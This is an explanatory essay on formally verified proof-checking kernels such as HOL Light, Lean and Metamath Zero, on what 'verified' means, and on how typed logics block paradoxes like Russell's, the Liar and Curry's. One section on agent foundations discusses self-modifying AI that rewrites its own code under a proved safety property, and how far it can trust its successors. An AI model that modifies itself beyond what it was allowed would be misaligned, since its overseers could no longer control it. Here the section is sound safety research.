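# Formally verified reasoning cores for AI, and how far their logic can resist paradox

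## What a reasoning core is and what verifying one means

A reasoning core is the part of a reasoning system that alone decides what counts as proved. The rest of the system may search, guess, learn from data or take advice from people to produce a proof, which the core then accepts or rejects. The best-developed cores are the kernels of proof assistants, programs such as HOL Light, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean in which mathematicians and engineers write proofs that a computer can check in every step. Developers now also use these kernels to check proofs written by language models, which are fluent but not always correct.

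The design relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. In propositional logic, whose formulas join whole sentences with "and", "or" and "not", a truth table settles every question. No procedure does this for higher-order logic, whose formulas can also refer to all properties and all functions. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (Nawaz, Malik and colleagues, 2019) explains that a person therefore has to help with the search. Checking a finished proof is still routine, at least if the steps are small, because it only requires comparing each step with the rules.

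Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, proposed building a proof with any tools, having them write out every step, and giving the result to a simple checker that does no searching. A reader who could never get through a million-line proof may still be able to read the checker. This helps only if the checker is shorter than the proof, which has not always been true. Pollack reports J Moore's remark that, for a long time, anyone who wanted to believe everything the early prover NQTHM had checked would have done better to read the proofs, because the program was longer than all of them combined. Today's kernels are smaller. Hales (2014), in *Developments in Formal Proofs*, counts about 400 lines for HOL Light's. *Generative Logic* (2025) says a system satisfies the "de Bruijn criterion" if a small program can check its proofs independently.

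In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected that a machine-checked proof cannot gain credibility gradually, as a theorem does when colleagues read and use it, and must be taken on faith or not at all. Pollack replies that colleagues can read the checker and run the same proof through checkers that other people wrote. This seems right, but colleagues are then reading a program instead of the proof, so a lot depends on exactly what they have established about the program.

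The generator can be anything, because a bad one wastes time but doesn't let falsehoods in, as a bad core does. In *ProofSketcher* (2026), the generator is a language model that writes a proof sketch in a typed format. The kernel expands the sketch into proof obligations without trusting the model. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) treats even the Lean prover as untrusted, along with the machine-learning module, because the prover builds proofs and only the kernel checks them. The search programs in *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which look for infinite algebraic counterexamples, may miss one or produce a file that Lean rejects, but they cannot get a false theorem past the kernel, "relative to the official encoding and permitted axioms".

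### A toy calculus

A formal language is a set of strings with spelling rules so exact that a program can tell which strings belong. Take a language whose only formulas are "even *n*" and "odd *n*", where *n* is a whole number from 0 up. An axiom is a formula that needs no proof, and here there is one: even 0. An inference rule permits a step from formulas already obtained to a new one. Here there are two:

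- from even *n*, infer odd *n* + 1;
- from odd *n*, infer even *n* + 1.

The axiom and the rules together make up the calculus. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows by a rule from an earlier line, and a theorem is the last line of some proof. For example, the list "even 0, odd 1, even 2, odd 3" proves odd 3. A checker goes down the list and tests each line against the axiom and the rules, so the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the list. Proof in this sense is always relative to a system. Shulman (2016) points out in *What is a Formal Proof?* that each foundational system for mathematics defines its own notion of proof.

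A calculus is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, which in this language means a pair even *n* and odd *n* for the same *n*. It is sound if everything it proves is true under its intended meaning, and complete if it proves every truth that its language can express. The toy calculus has all three properties, but a small change can remove some of them and leave others. Without the rule that leads from odd to even, the calculus proves only even 0 and odd 1, so it is still sound and consistent but no longer complete. If both rules are kept and the axiom is replaced with odd 0, the theorems are odd 0, even 1, odd 2 and so on. All of them are false, but no two contradict each other, so a proof of consistency does not show that the theorems are true.

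Of the three, completeness is the one a core can do without. An incomplete core turns away some true statements, which is a nuisance; an unsound one certifies false ones. (For calculi that contain ordinary arithmetic, Gödel's theorems take completeness off the table anyway.)

The toy calculus is sound. Its axiom is true, because 0 is even, and each rule leads from a truth to a truth, because adding one to a number changes its parity. By induction on the length of the proof, every line of every proof is true. Consistency follows, since no number is both even and odd. This argument belongs to the meta-theory, the theory used to reason about a calculus, which here is ordinary arithmetic. The toy calculus is the object theory, the one being reasoned about. It cannot express this argument, because its formulas can only give the parity of one number at a time.

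With the toy example nobody would confuse the two. It gets harder when a logic is strong enough to describe itself. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, work with HOL, the higher-order logic of HOL Light, on both levels, and call the object theory "inner HOL" and the meta-theory "outer HOL". Their soundness theorem for the inference rules has this form:

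$$\vdash \; \big( (T,H) \vdash_{\text{inner}} c \;\Rightarrow\; (T,H) \models c \big)$$

The turnstile at the far left marks the whole line as a theorem of outer HOL. The rest of the line states that inner HOL is sound, meaning that if inner HOL proves *c* from the assumptions *H* in the theory *T*, then *c* is true whenever the assumptions are, in every model of *T* (every way of interpreting its symbols that satisfies its axioms). The theorem also assumes that there is a universe of sets in which to interpret inner HOL. Outer HOL cannot prove that such a universe exists.

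### Four claims behind the word "verified"

"The core is verified" may mean any of four things, and only some of them are mathematical. No proof could therefore guarantee the "100% accuracy" that Nawaz and colleagues attribute to the use of mathematics in modelling and analysis.

| Claim | What kind of question it is | How it could fail for the toy calculus |
|---|---|---|
| The calculus is consistent | Mathematical | Someone adds the axiom even 5 |
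| The program follows the calculus | About software, though open to proof once the programming language has an exact definition | A slip in the code leaves out the comparison of numbers, and the checker accepts even 9 after odd 2 |
| The machine code follows the program | About software, and at the bottom about physics | The compiler mistranslates the comparison, or a flipped memory bit turns odd 7 into odd 6 |
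| The checked statement says what someone intended | Human judgement | Someone miscounts 13 boxes as 12 and checks even 12 to show that two trucks can share them equally |

The consistency argument for a real calculus works the same way as the one for the toy calculus. Hales interprets each type of HOL as a set and each term as an element of such a set. He calls a formula valid if it is true under every interpretation that makes its assumptions true. He then checks that HOL's three axioms are valid and that its ten inference rules never lead from valid formulas to an invalid one. The formula FALSE is not valid, so it cannot be proved in HOL. The argument is carried out in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, so it shows that HOL is consistent if ZFC is. That gives no assurance to someone who doubts ZFC, but few people who want to use HOL do. The argument also leaves out the rules by which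 users introduce new constants and types, which later work had to cover.

A consistent calculus does not help if the kernel implements a different one. As a program, a kernel is sound if it accepts only what its calculus proves. Hales gives several reasons to think that HOL Light's kernel has no bugs: it is short, many experts have read it, and it has a formal proof of correctness, carried out in HOL Light itself with an extra axiom and rechecked in two other systems. He also lists gaps in that proof. The implementation language, OCaml, let programmers alter existing strings, so someone could edit a theorem to state something other than what the kernel had proved. The correctness proof used a translation of the kernel's source code into HOL that did not capture this feature of OCaml. In practice, a proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical description of it, so the description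 must also be correct.

The source code depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Researchers can verify much of this stack too, and Hales reports that by 2014 most links existed in a verified chain from HOL Light's kernel down to machine code. The chain has to end at the physical hardware, where alpha particles flip bits in memory and no theorem prevents it. Pollack concludes that machine-checked mathematics depends on empirical knowledge of the physical world in a way that conventional mathematics does not. He counts this as a failure of his own project, which was to make believing a formal proof no different in principle from believing one in a journal. He worries less about it in practice, because people can run the same checker under different compilers and on different processors, and he does not find it credible that independent platforms would err in the same way.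 A bug in the checker itself would survive every such change, so he puts the effort into the checker.

Some systems trust more software than they strictly need to, for speed. *count-catcher* (2026) takes the output of model counters, programs that count how many truth assignments satisfy a formula, and turns it into Lean theorems. It runs part of the check as compiled code, so its trusted base (everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to be believable) includes Lean's compiler and runtime. The trusted base also includes some fast library functions that nobody has proved equivalent to the slow ones they replace.

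That leaves the question of whether the formal statement means what was intended, which Pollack thinks discussions of reliability sometimes overlook. No machine can settle whether a formula expresses Fermat's last theorem, because that requires comparing the formula with an idea in someone's head. A person must therefore read the final statement, any outstanding assumptions, and the definitions the statement uses, directly or indirectly, but need not read the proof. The account of *count-catcher* acknowledges that its theorems concern the Lean definitions of models and model counts, and that a mistake in those definitions "would not show up in the proofs". Its developers also compared the checker's verdicts on small formulas with counts by plain enumeration. Such tests can expose a discrepancy, but only in formulas small enough to enumerate.

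### Three senses of resistance to paradox

In logic, a paradox is an argument that reaches a contradiction through steps that all look acceptable. Calling a core resistant to paradox may mean any of the following.

The strictest meaning is that the calculus is consistent, i.e. no contradiction can be derived in it. HOL Light, Rocq and Lean all aim for consistency, and they need it because their logics contain the rule of explosion, by which a single contradiction makes every formula a theorem.

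In a weaker sense, a logic resists paradox if it can contain a contradiction without proving every statement. Suppose someone adds the axiom even 5 to the toy calculus. It now proves both even 5 and odd 5, and its two rules produce the same contradiction for 6, 7 and every later number. It still does not prove odd 2, and everything it proves about the numbers below 5 is still correct. If explosion were added as a rule, odd 2 would follow at once. A logic that resists paradox in this weaker sense therefore omits explosion, and usually some other familiar rules that would make explosion derivable.

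The remaining sense concerns the values of sentences, and it matters only for languages that can refer to their own sentences, which the toy language cannot do. A value is stable if working out the sentence again from that value returns the same value. For the sentence "this sentence is false", neither true nor false is stable, because if it is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, allow values in between, and let negation turn a value *x* into 1 − *x*, the sentence has the stable value ½, which solves *x* = 1 − *x*. Stable values are a fact about meaning, and we can't infer from them what a kernel will accept until someone shows that the kernel's rules respect them. A core could therefore be resistant in this sense and still prove a contradiction.

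### Why agent-foundations researchers wanted a core

Agent foundations is the study of idealised reasoning agents, to find out what a reliable one would look like even in principle. Much of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One problem in the field, described in Kumar's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, is to build a system that is free to improve itself in any way, so long as a given safety property never fails. In his slides, Kumar calls the design for this a "suggester-verifier architecture". It again pairs a generator with a core, but the generator now proposes changes to the system itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an earlier, similar design, which rewrites any part of its own code once it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful.

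Proofs are desirable because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one of a million rewrites does so is about 63 percent. Testing can lower the risk of each rewrite, but the risks still accumulate. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, argues that proofs are as strong as their axioms, and that if the axioms are true there is no significant further chance of failure at each step. The remaining risk is an error in the axioms or the core, and it does not grow with the number of rewrites.

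The four claims differ in whether their risks are shared across rewrites. A flaw in the calculus or in the kernel's code is a shared risk. Hardware faults can occur afresh in every run, although rechecking a proof makes them rarer. The meaning of the statement stays a single risk only if every rewrite has to satisfy the same safety property, written in the same definitions. An agent that revises its picture of the world, and with it the terms in which it describes safety, has a new statement to get right each time.

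Yudkowsky himself calls the setting very far from how a realistic AI would work, and he limits the argument to certain rewrites made in the predictable environment of a computer chip. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* questions whether the problem needs advance work, since an AI that reasons at human level is also as good as people at judging whether a system is reliable, so people can leave the problem to it. That may be so, but human-level judgement is not obviously good enough for a million changes in a row, and an AI that took over the job would face the same accumulating risk of error. It might well use a core too, and it would then have to decide how far to trust a successor that relies on the same one. According to Kumar, a system with too little self-trust cannot make even simple changes to itself, while one with too much reasons unsoundly about its successors.

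## How a small proof-checking core works

Most proof assistants keep their core small with one of two designs. In the LCF design, which HOL Light follows, only the kernel can build theorems. In the proof-term design, which Lean and Rocq follow, other code writes out a complete proof and the kernel checks it.

### Theorems that only the kernel can make

Robin Milner's group built the LCF prover in Edinburgh in the 1970s. *Why not just use Lean?* (Paulson, 2026) credits Milner with discovering that a prover doesn't need to store proofs if its programming language has abstract data types. Any code may hold and pass around values of an abstract data type, but only a fixed list of functions may create them. In an LCF kernel, the abstract type is the type of theorems, and those functions are the inference rules.

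For the toy calculus of even and odd numbers, such a kernel would provide one ready-made theorem, even 0, and one function for each of the two rules. The function for the first rule takes a theorem of the form even *n*, returns the theorem odd *n* + 1, and stops with an error if its input has any other form. A program can derive odd 3 from even 0 in three calls. A program that declares even 9 a theorem will not compile, because text does not have the type of theorems.

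The kernel checks each step as it happens and keeps only the resulting theorem. Harrison (2001), in *The LCF Approach to Theorem Proving*, explains that users can program more powerful rules on top, as long as those rules work by calling the primitive ones. In the toy calculus, a user might write a function that derives "*n* + 2 is even" from "*n* is even". A mistake in the function could raise an error or produce an unwanted theorem, but it could not produce a theorem that doesn't follow from the primitive rules.

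Paulson writes that ML, the language family that includes OCaml, makes cheating impossible. Older versions of OCaml are an exception because their strings can be edited, so the language's type system is part of the trusted base.

### Proofs that a separate checker reads

The other design goes back to N. G. de Bruijn's AUTOMATH, from 1968. Here the prover produces a proof object, which is data containing the whole proof, and a separate program checks it. The list "even 0, odd 1, even 2, odd 3" is a proof object for the toy calculus.

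In Lean and Rocq, each statement corresponds to a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "*p* implies *p*" is the function that takes a proof of *p* and returns it unchanged. The kernel checks a proof by working out the expression's type and comparing it with the statement. This correspondence is optional, though. Paulson points out that AUTOMATH users set up their logic with axioms much like those in any textbook.

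Anyone can check a stored proof with a different checker. Besides Lean's C++ reference kernel, slides by Lean (2026) list nanoda and nanobruijn, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. They also list a website where anyone can submit another checker. To check an LCF proof independently, someone has to rerun the program that produced it or modify the kernel to record its steps.

Lean and Rocq store tens of megabytes of proofs, which Paulson considers a waste of memory. He is right that later proofs need only a theorem's statement, because both systems treat all proofs of the same proposition as equal. But a second checker needs the proofs themselves, and keeping them seems worth some memory for anyone worried about bugs in the first checker.

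### Inside HOL Light's kernel

HOL Light has four kinds of expression: variables, constants, applications of a function to an argument, and abstractions such as λ*x*. *x* + 1, the function that adds one. Every expression has a type. The kernel starts with two kinds of type, the truth values and the functions from one type to another, and with a single constant, equality. A theorem consists of a conclusion and a possibly empty set of assumptions. Harrison (2023), in *HOL Light from the foundations*, lists the ten primitive rules:

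| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | nothing | *t* = *t* |
| TRANS | *s* = *t* and *t* = *u* | *s* = *u* |
| MK_COMB | *s* = *t* and *u* = *v* | *s*(*u*) = *t*(*v*) |
| ABS | *s* = *t* | (λ*x*. *s*) = (λ*x*. *t*) |
| BETA | nothing | (λ*x*. *t*) *x* = *t* |
| ASSUME | nothing | *p*, under the assumption *p* |
| EQ_MP | *p* = *q* and *p* | *q* |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | *p* and *q*, each possibly under the assumption of the other | *p* = *q*, without those two assumptions |
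| INST | a theorem with free variables | the same theorem with terms in their place |
| INST_TYPE | a theorem with type variables | the same theorem with types in their place |

Assumptions carry over from the premises to the conclusion unless the table shows otherwise. Some rules also have side conditions. For example, ABS requires that *x* not occur free in the assumptions. Without this condition, the assumption *x* = 0 would yield (λ*x*. *x*) = (λ*x*. 0), so if any one number equaled 0, every number would.

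The kernel has no rule for the symmetry of equality, so users have to derive it. The derivation starts from a theorem *s* = *t* that the kernel has already produced, and uses the fact that *s* = *t* is shorthand for a function applied to two arguments in turn, ((=) *s*) *t*.

1. REFL gives (=) = (=), because equality is itself a constant.
2. MK_COMB applies the two sides of line 1 to the two sides of *s* = *t* and gives ((=) *s*) = ((=) *t*).
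3. REFL gives *s* = *s*.
4. MK_COMB applies the two sides of line 2 to the two sides of line 3 and gives (*s* = *s*) = (*t* = *s*).
5. EQ_MP takes line 4 and line 3 and gives *t* = *s*.

*HOL Light* (Harrison, 2009) shows the code for SYM, a short function outside the kernel that derives t = s from s = t. It takes five primitive steps to make an inference that a mathematician would not mention.

The kernel has no rules for "and", "implies" or "for all" either. HOL Light defines them all from equality. Truth, ⊤, is the statement (λ*p*. *p*) = (λ*p*. *p*), which REFL proves in one step. "For all *x*, *P*(*x*)" means that *P* equals the function that always returns ⊤. "*p* implies *q*" means that (*p* and *q*) = *p*. To derive *q* from this implication and a proof of *p*, the prover uses SYM to get *p* = (*p* and *q*), EQ_MP to get "*p* and *q*", and a few more steps to extract *q*. Falsity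 is the statement "for all *p*, *p*". Proving it therefore proves every *p*, so explosion needs no rule of its own.

This much already supports some real mathematics. For general use, according to the manual chapter *Primitive Basis of HOL Light*, the system adds three axioms:

- Extensionality, in the form (λ*x*. *t* *x*) = *t*, from which it follows that two functions are equal if they agree on every argument.
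- Choice, which introduces a constant ε that picks, for any property that something has, a thing that has it.
- Infinity, which says that a new basic type of "individuals" has infinitely many members.

In *HOL Light*, pqnelson counted 396 lines in the September 2016 version of the HOL Light kernel, excluding 128 blank lines and 148 lines of comments. That agrees with Hales's figure of about 400. Bernstein (2026) writes that HOL Light has survived particularly intense audits, and that this kind of confidence is why people are happy to let language models write the proofs.

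### Adding definitions safely

Mathematicians constantly add definitions, and each one can introduce a contradiction. Harrison recalls that Edinburgh LCF protected the inference rules but left users to assert axioms for their definitions, and it was easy to assert inconsistent ones. Mike Gordon's original HOL system, from the 1980s, put definitions under the kernel's control as well.

HOL Light's kernel has two rules for adding definitions. The first takes an unused name *c* and an expression *t*, and returns the theorem *c* = *t*. The expression *t* must have no free variables. If *c* = *x* were allowed, substituting for *x* with INST would give both *c* = 0 and *c* = 1, and then 0 = 1. Every type variable in *t* must also appear in the type of *c*. Otherwise someone could define *c* as the statement "type α has exactly one member", where α stands for any type, and substituting for α with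 INST_TYPE would make the same *c* true for one choice of α and false for another.

The second rule creates a new type as a copy of part of an existing one. The user has to supply a theorem showing that the part has a member, because every type in HOL must have one. Both rules are conservative, meaning that any theorem that doesn't mention the new constant or type was provable without it. A definition that obeys the rules therefore cannot make a consistent theory inconsistent.

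Users want more convenient kinds of definition than these, such as defining the even numbers as the smallest collection that contains 0 and contains *n* + 2 whenever it contains *n*. Many provers build such inductive definitions into the kernel, and Harrison remarks that they "very often get them wrong". HOL Light instead uses ordinary code outside the kernel to translate the request into an explicit definition, roughly "*a* is even if *a* belongs to every collection that contains 0 and is closed under adding 2", and pass it to the first rule. The code then proves three theorems: the even numbers satisfy both clauses, they are the smallest collection that does, and every even number is either 0 or two more than an even number. This code was hard to write, but a bug in it cannot produce a false theorem.

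### A smaller and a larger kernel

Metamath Zero is more austere than HOL Light, and Lean 4 is far richer.

| | Inside the kernel | Left outside | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath Zero | Substitution into earlier theorems; unfolding of definitions; reading the statement file | Axioms (in the statement file); renaming of bound variables; all computation; proof search | Other software must spell out every step |
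| HOL Light | Ten rules; simple types; two rules for definitions | Connectives; inductive definitions; arithmetic; proof search | Slow calculation with large numbers |
| Lean 4 | Types that depend on values; universe levels; inductive types; evaluation of functions; fast arithmetic | Tactics; translation of user input into proof terms; the compiler | Much more code to trust, and expensive equality tests |

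*Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) splits a piece of formal mathematics into two files. A readable text file contains the axioms, definitions and statements to prove, and a binary file contains the proofs, which nobody has to read. Carneiro imagines a public competition to prove Fermat's last theorem, in which strangers may submit "gigabytes-long machine learned proofs" in bad faith. The organiser would write the statement file, and the checker would have to withstand any proof file.

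The proof file is a list of instructions for a simple machine with a stack. Some instructions build expressions, and another applies an earlier theorem. To apply a theorem, the checker takes the expressions to substitute and the claimed result from the stack, compares the result with the theorem's stored statement, confirms that the required hypotheses are already proved, and puts the result back as a new theorem. It never searches. The file also instructs the checker to build each repeated expression only once, so the checker can test whether two expressions are equal by comparing their memory addresses.

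Carneiro's Metamath Zero checker took about 195 milliseconds to check a translation of set.mm, a library of more than 34,000 proofs in ZFC set theory. The standard libraries of Isabelle, Coq and Lean took over an hour to compile. The comparison is unfair, as Carneiro says, because compiling one of those libraries includes finding many of the proofs, which Metamath Zero leaves to other programs. He also reports that the proofs in a smaller library on Peano arithmetic took 306 milliseconds to compile and 2 milliseconds to check.

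His checker also runs as a separate process. HOL Light's kernel shares memory with the rest of the prover, as does a kernel built into a larger C++ program. In C++, certain errors anywhere in the program can corrupt any other part, so such a kernel's correctness depends on code far outside it. With a separate process, the operating system keeps other programs out of the checker's memory, though this requires trusting the operating system. The file format makes it easy to write more checkers, and *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes one that can run in a web browser.

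The weak logic is less inconvenient than one might expect. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) reports that the same description of a processor's instructions takes 766 lines in Lean, 1,095 in Metamath Zero and about 1,600 in Sail, a language designed for this purpose. These figures compare the lengths of statements, and the difference would probably be larger for proofs written by hand.

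Lean's kernel has to do much more for each proof. Types in Lean can depend on values, so each number *n* has its own type of lists of length *n*. Types themselves have types, arranged in numbered levels called universes to block a paradox. Users can declare inductive types, such as lists or trees, and the kernel checks that each declaration has a safe form and then supplies the matching principle of induction. Most mathematics in Lean also uses three axioms. Under one, equivalent propositions are equal. Another is a form of choice, and the third concerns quotients, the types formed by treating related things as equal. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows all three in the output of a Lean command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

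The kernel also computes. It accepts two expressions as the same if it can evaluate them to a common form, a relation known as definitional equality. A proof of 2 + 2 = 4 can therefore just state that both sides are the same, and the kernel does the addition. The logic defines a number by counting up from zero, which is slow for large numbers, so the kernel uses fast built-in arithmetic for those. HOL Light has to justify such calculations by primitive inferences. Harrison found that many automatic procedures run this way without unacceptable slowness, but he made an exception for arithmetic with very large numbers.

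Definitional equality has awkward limits. In Paulson's example, *T*(*N* + 1) and *T*(1 + *N*) are different types when *N* is a variable, because evaluation alone does not turn one expression into the other. A user with a list of length 1 + *N* who needs one of length *N* + 1 has to convert it explicitly. Paulson notes that testing even this restricted form of equality is a heavy computational burden.

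### The argument over what belongs in a kernel

Paulson, a co-creator of Isabelle, discussed this question in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on his blog Machine Logic in July 2026, after a bug in Lean's kernel let through a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches are stored in a list of trees. A similar bug in HOL Light's code for data types could not have let a false proof through, because that code must derive every theorem using the kernel's rules.

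In a passage of the post quoted on Hacker News, Paulson observes that only calculi with proof objects seem to need to put everything into the kernel. Another commenter suggests that this is because a system that keeps its proofs has to stop them from becoming enormous, and a proof term can leave out any step that the kernel will recompute. In HOL Light, a long chain of small steps takes time to run but doesn't have to be stored.

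Metamath Zero shows that proof objects don't require a large kernel, at least for the set.mm library, although they do make one tempting. It stores every step, computes nothing, and still checks the library in a fifth of a second. It is less clear whether its small kernel would stay fast on proofs that consist mostly of calculation. Carneiro said in 2019 that he still had to try larger and less optimised libraries.

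Calculation is also the best argument for a rich kernel. In proof by reflection, a user writes a program that tests some property, proves once that a positive answer is always right, and then has the kernel run the program on each case. The proof of each case only has to name the program and its input, however long the program runs. As a commenter on Hacker News points out, Georges Gonthier relied on the kernel in this way when he formalised the four colour theorem in Coq. Proving the theorem requires checking many map configurations, and writing out every step would have produced an enormous proof.

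Users of Rocq and Lean also want to run the functions they reason about, but this seems a weaker reason to build recursion and evaluation into the kernel, because Isabelle can export working programs from users' definitions outside its kernel. It is also unclear whether mathematicians need types that depend on values. Paulson says that in 2017 he would have been much more cautious about what mathematics Isabelle could handle without them, and that he and his colleagues then learned how to do much more. He still advises people to use Lean if their colleagues know it and its library has what they need, so kernel size evidently doesn't determine which system most users choose.

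A kernel can also be too small. Metamath, the predecessor of Metamath Zero, treats definitions as axioms, and its official rules do not require a checker to test whether definitions are safe. A separate tool can run that test, but in 2019 only one of the 17 known Metamath checkers included it. The library's consistency therefore depended on a test outside the kernel. For this reason, Carneiro moved definitions into Metamath Zero's kernel, which made the program somewhat longer but brought the test into the trusted base.

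One Hacker News commenter, who is developing a prover called Practal, proposes a compromise. The kernel would start from a logic with a simple meaning, and users could add a fast procedure once they had proved it correct. That might give most of the speed of Lean's kernel with far less code to trust. The kernel would need a rule for accepting a procedure's answers based on such a proof, and someone would have to show that this rule is sound.

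## How paradoxes arise and how typed logics block them

HOL Light's types, Lean's universe levels and the kernel's check on inductive declarations all exist to block particular contradictions, most of which were known before computers existed. Each contradiction follows in a few steps from assumptions that look harmless, and a calculus avoids it by dropping one of those assumptions.

### Russell's set

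Naive comprehension is the intuitive principle that for every condition, there is a set whose members are exactly the things that satisfy it. For example, "*x* is prime" determines the set of primes. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the condition "*x* is not a member of *x*". Under naive comprehension, this condition determines a set, which we can call *R*. The symbol ∈ means "is a member of", and ∉ means "is not a member of".

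1. For every *x*, *x* ∈ *R* if and only if *x* ∉ *x* (naive comprehension).
2. *R* ∈ *R* if and only if *R* ∉ *R* (line 1, with *R* for *x*).
3. Suppose *R* ∈ *R*. Then *R* ∉ *R* by line 2, which contradicts the supposition. So *R* ∉ *R*.
4. *R* ∈ *R* (lines 2 and 3).

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. The derivation needs naive comprehension, negation, and a language in which "*x* ∈ *x*" is a meaningful formula. It does not assume that *R* either is or is not a member of itself, so giving up the law of excluded middle would not prevent the contradiction.

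A barber who shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves leads to the same contradiction, but we can conclude that no such barber exists. We can't conclude the same about *R*, because naive comprehension guarantees that it exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox*, naive comprehension was not a separate assumption in Gottlob Frege's system but followed from his basic law V, which says that two conditions determine the same collection exactly when the same things satisfy both. Russell's letter reached Frege in 1902, when the second volume of his life's work was in press.

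Ernst Zermelo's remedy of 1908, the axiom of separation, allows a condition to pick out only members of a set that already exists. Given a set *A*, there is a set *R*<sub>A</sub> of the members of *A* that are not members of themselves. Line 2 becomes "*R*<sub>A</sub> ∈ *R*<sub>A</sub> if and only if *R*<sub>A</sub> ∈ *A* and *R*<sub>A</sub> ∉ *R*<sub>A</sub>". This is contradictory only if *R*<sub>A</sub> ∈ *A*, so the old argument proves that *R*<sub>A</sub> is not in *A*. Since *A* could be any set, no set contains everything.

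Russell's remedy was a hierarchy of types: individuals, properties of individuals, properties of those properties, and so on. A property applies only to things of the type just below it, so no formula applies a property to itself. HOL Light's simple types work this way. In its notation, Russell's property would be λ*x*. ¬(*x* *x*), where ¬ means "not". If *x* has type *A*, applying *x* to *x* requires *x* to also have the type of functions from *A* to truth values, but these two types are never the same. The kernel's code for building expressions therefore rejects the property before any inference rule is used.

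Types also prevent a kind of endless calculation. Without them, if *R* *x* means ¬(*x* *x*), then *R* *R* unfolds to ¬(*R* *R*), then ¬¬(*R* *R*), and so on forever. According to the normalisation theorem, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Type Theory* (2006), evaluating any expression with a simple type eventually stops.

### The Liar, Curry's sentence and Tarski's hierarchy

Let *L* be the sentence "*L* is not true", and suppose the language has a truth predicate for which "*S* is true" holds if and only if *S*, for every sentence *S*.

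1. *L* is true if and only if *L* (the truth principle).
2. *L* is true if and only if *L* is not true (line 1 and the definition of *L*).
3. Suppose *L* is true. Then it is not true, by line 2, which contradicts the supposition. So *L* is not true.
4. *L* is true (lines 2 and 3).

The liar paradox is Russell's argument with truth in place of membership. It needs negation, a sentence that refers to itself, and a truth predicate that covers that sentence. Self-reference is hard to ban because any language with enough arithmetic can simulate it by coding sentences as numbers.

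Haskell Curry's paradox doesn't need negation. Let *k* be the sentence "if *k* is true, then *P*", where *P* is any claim, such as "all numbers are prime".

1. Suppose *k* is true.
2. If *k* is true, then *P* (line 1 and the truth principle, because this sentence is *k*).
3. *P* (line 2, together with line 1 **used a second time**).
4. If *k* is true, then *P* (lines 1 to 3, no longer under the supposition).
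5. *k* is true (line 4 and the truth principle, because line 4 is *k*).
6. *P* (lines 4 and 5).

Line 2 depends on the supposition, and line 3 uses the supposition again to derive *P* from line 2. Line 4 combines these two uses into one. The contraction rule permits this, and some logics block the paradox by dropping that rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) reports Arthur Prior's observation that Russell's paradox uses only the properties that negation shares with implication. If "not *Q*" means "if *Q*, then a contradiction", the Liar is Curry's sentence with a contradiction for *P*. Removing explosion is therefore not enough to make a logic safe. Someone who accepts a contradiction about *L* and refuses to infer anything from it still has to accept *P* by the six lines above, unless they also change the rules for "if". Akama and Miyamoto (2008) apply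 the same argument to sets, deriving an arbitrary formula from naive comprehension and contraction by using the set of all *x* such that if *x* ∈ *x*, then *P*.

Curry's argument also works without a full truth principle if "true" is replaced with "provable", in an informal sense. Line 2 then needs only the reflection principle, that whatever is provable holds, and line 5 needs only the principle that whatever one has just proved is provable. This version, a form of the paradox of the Knower, is more worrying for a reasoning core than the original, because a system that trusts its own proofs seems to need both principles.

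Alfred Tarski's remedy for the Liar is a hierarchy of languages. Language 0 has no truth predicate. Language 1 adds the predicate "true₀", which applies only to sentences of language 0, language 2 adds "true₁" for sentences of language 1, and so on. The closest counterpart to the Liar is the sentence *L*₁, "*L*₁ is not true₀". Because it contains "true₀", it belongs to language 1, so the truth principle for "true₀" does not cover it and line 1 of the derivation is unavailable. *L*₁ is true, because no sentence outside language 0 is true₀, and language 2 can express its truth using "true₁". Curry's sentence cannot be used to derive *P* for the same reason.

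Fallenstein and Kumar's two copies of HOL are two levels of such a hierarchy. Outer HOL defines truth in a model for the sentences of inner HOL, but not for its own. Tarski also proved that, given classical logic and enough arithmetic, a language cannot define truth for all its own sentences, so a better-designed truth predicate would not remove the need for something like his hierarchy.

### Girard's paradox

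Lean and Rocq sort their types into numbered levels instead of using one type, Type, that contains every type, including itself. Per Martin-Löf's original type theory used this simpler design until Jean-Yves Girard showed that the theory was inconsistent, according to *type universe*, an entry in the mathematical wiki nLab.

Russell's argument does not carry over directly, because in these systems the checker determines whether "*x* has type *y*", and users cannot negate that statement inside a formula. Girard instead used a paradox about ordinals that goes back to Cesare Burali-Forti in 1897. A well-ordering is an order in which no sequence can descend forever, such as the usual order of the whole numbers from 0 up. Ordinals measure the lengths of well-orderings, including infinite ones. The opening steps below come from nLab's *Burali-Forti's paradox*.

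1. Suppose there is a set, Ord, of all ordinals.
2. The order of the ordinals by length is a well-ordering of Ord.
3. Ord therefore has a length Ω, which is an ordinal.
4. Ω is greater than every member of Ord, because each ordinal is the length of the part of Ord below it, and the whole of a well-ordering is longer than any such part.
5. Ω is a member of Ord (lines 1 and 3), so Ω is greater than itself.
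6. The sequence Ω, Ω, Ω, … then goes down forever, which contradicts line 2.

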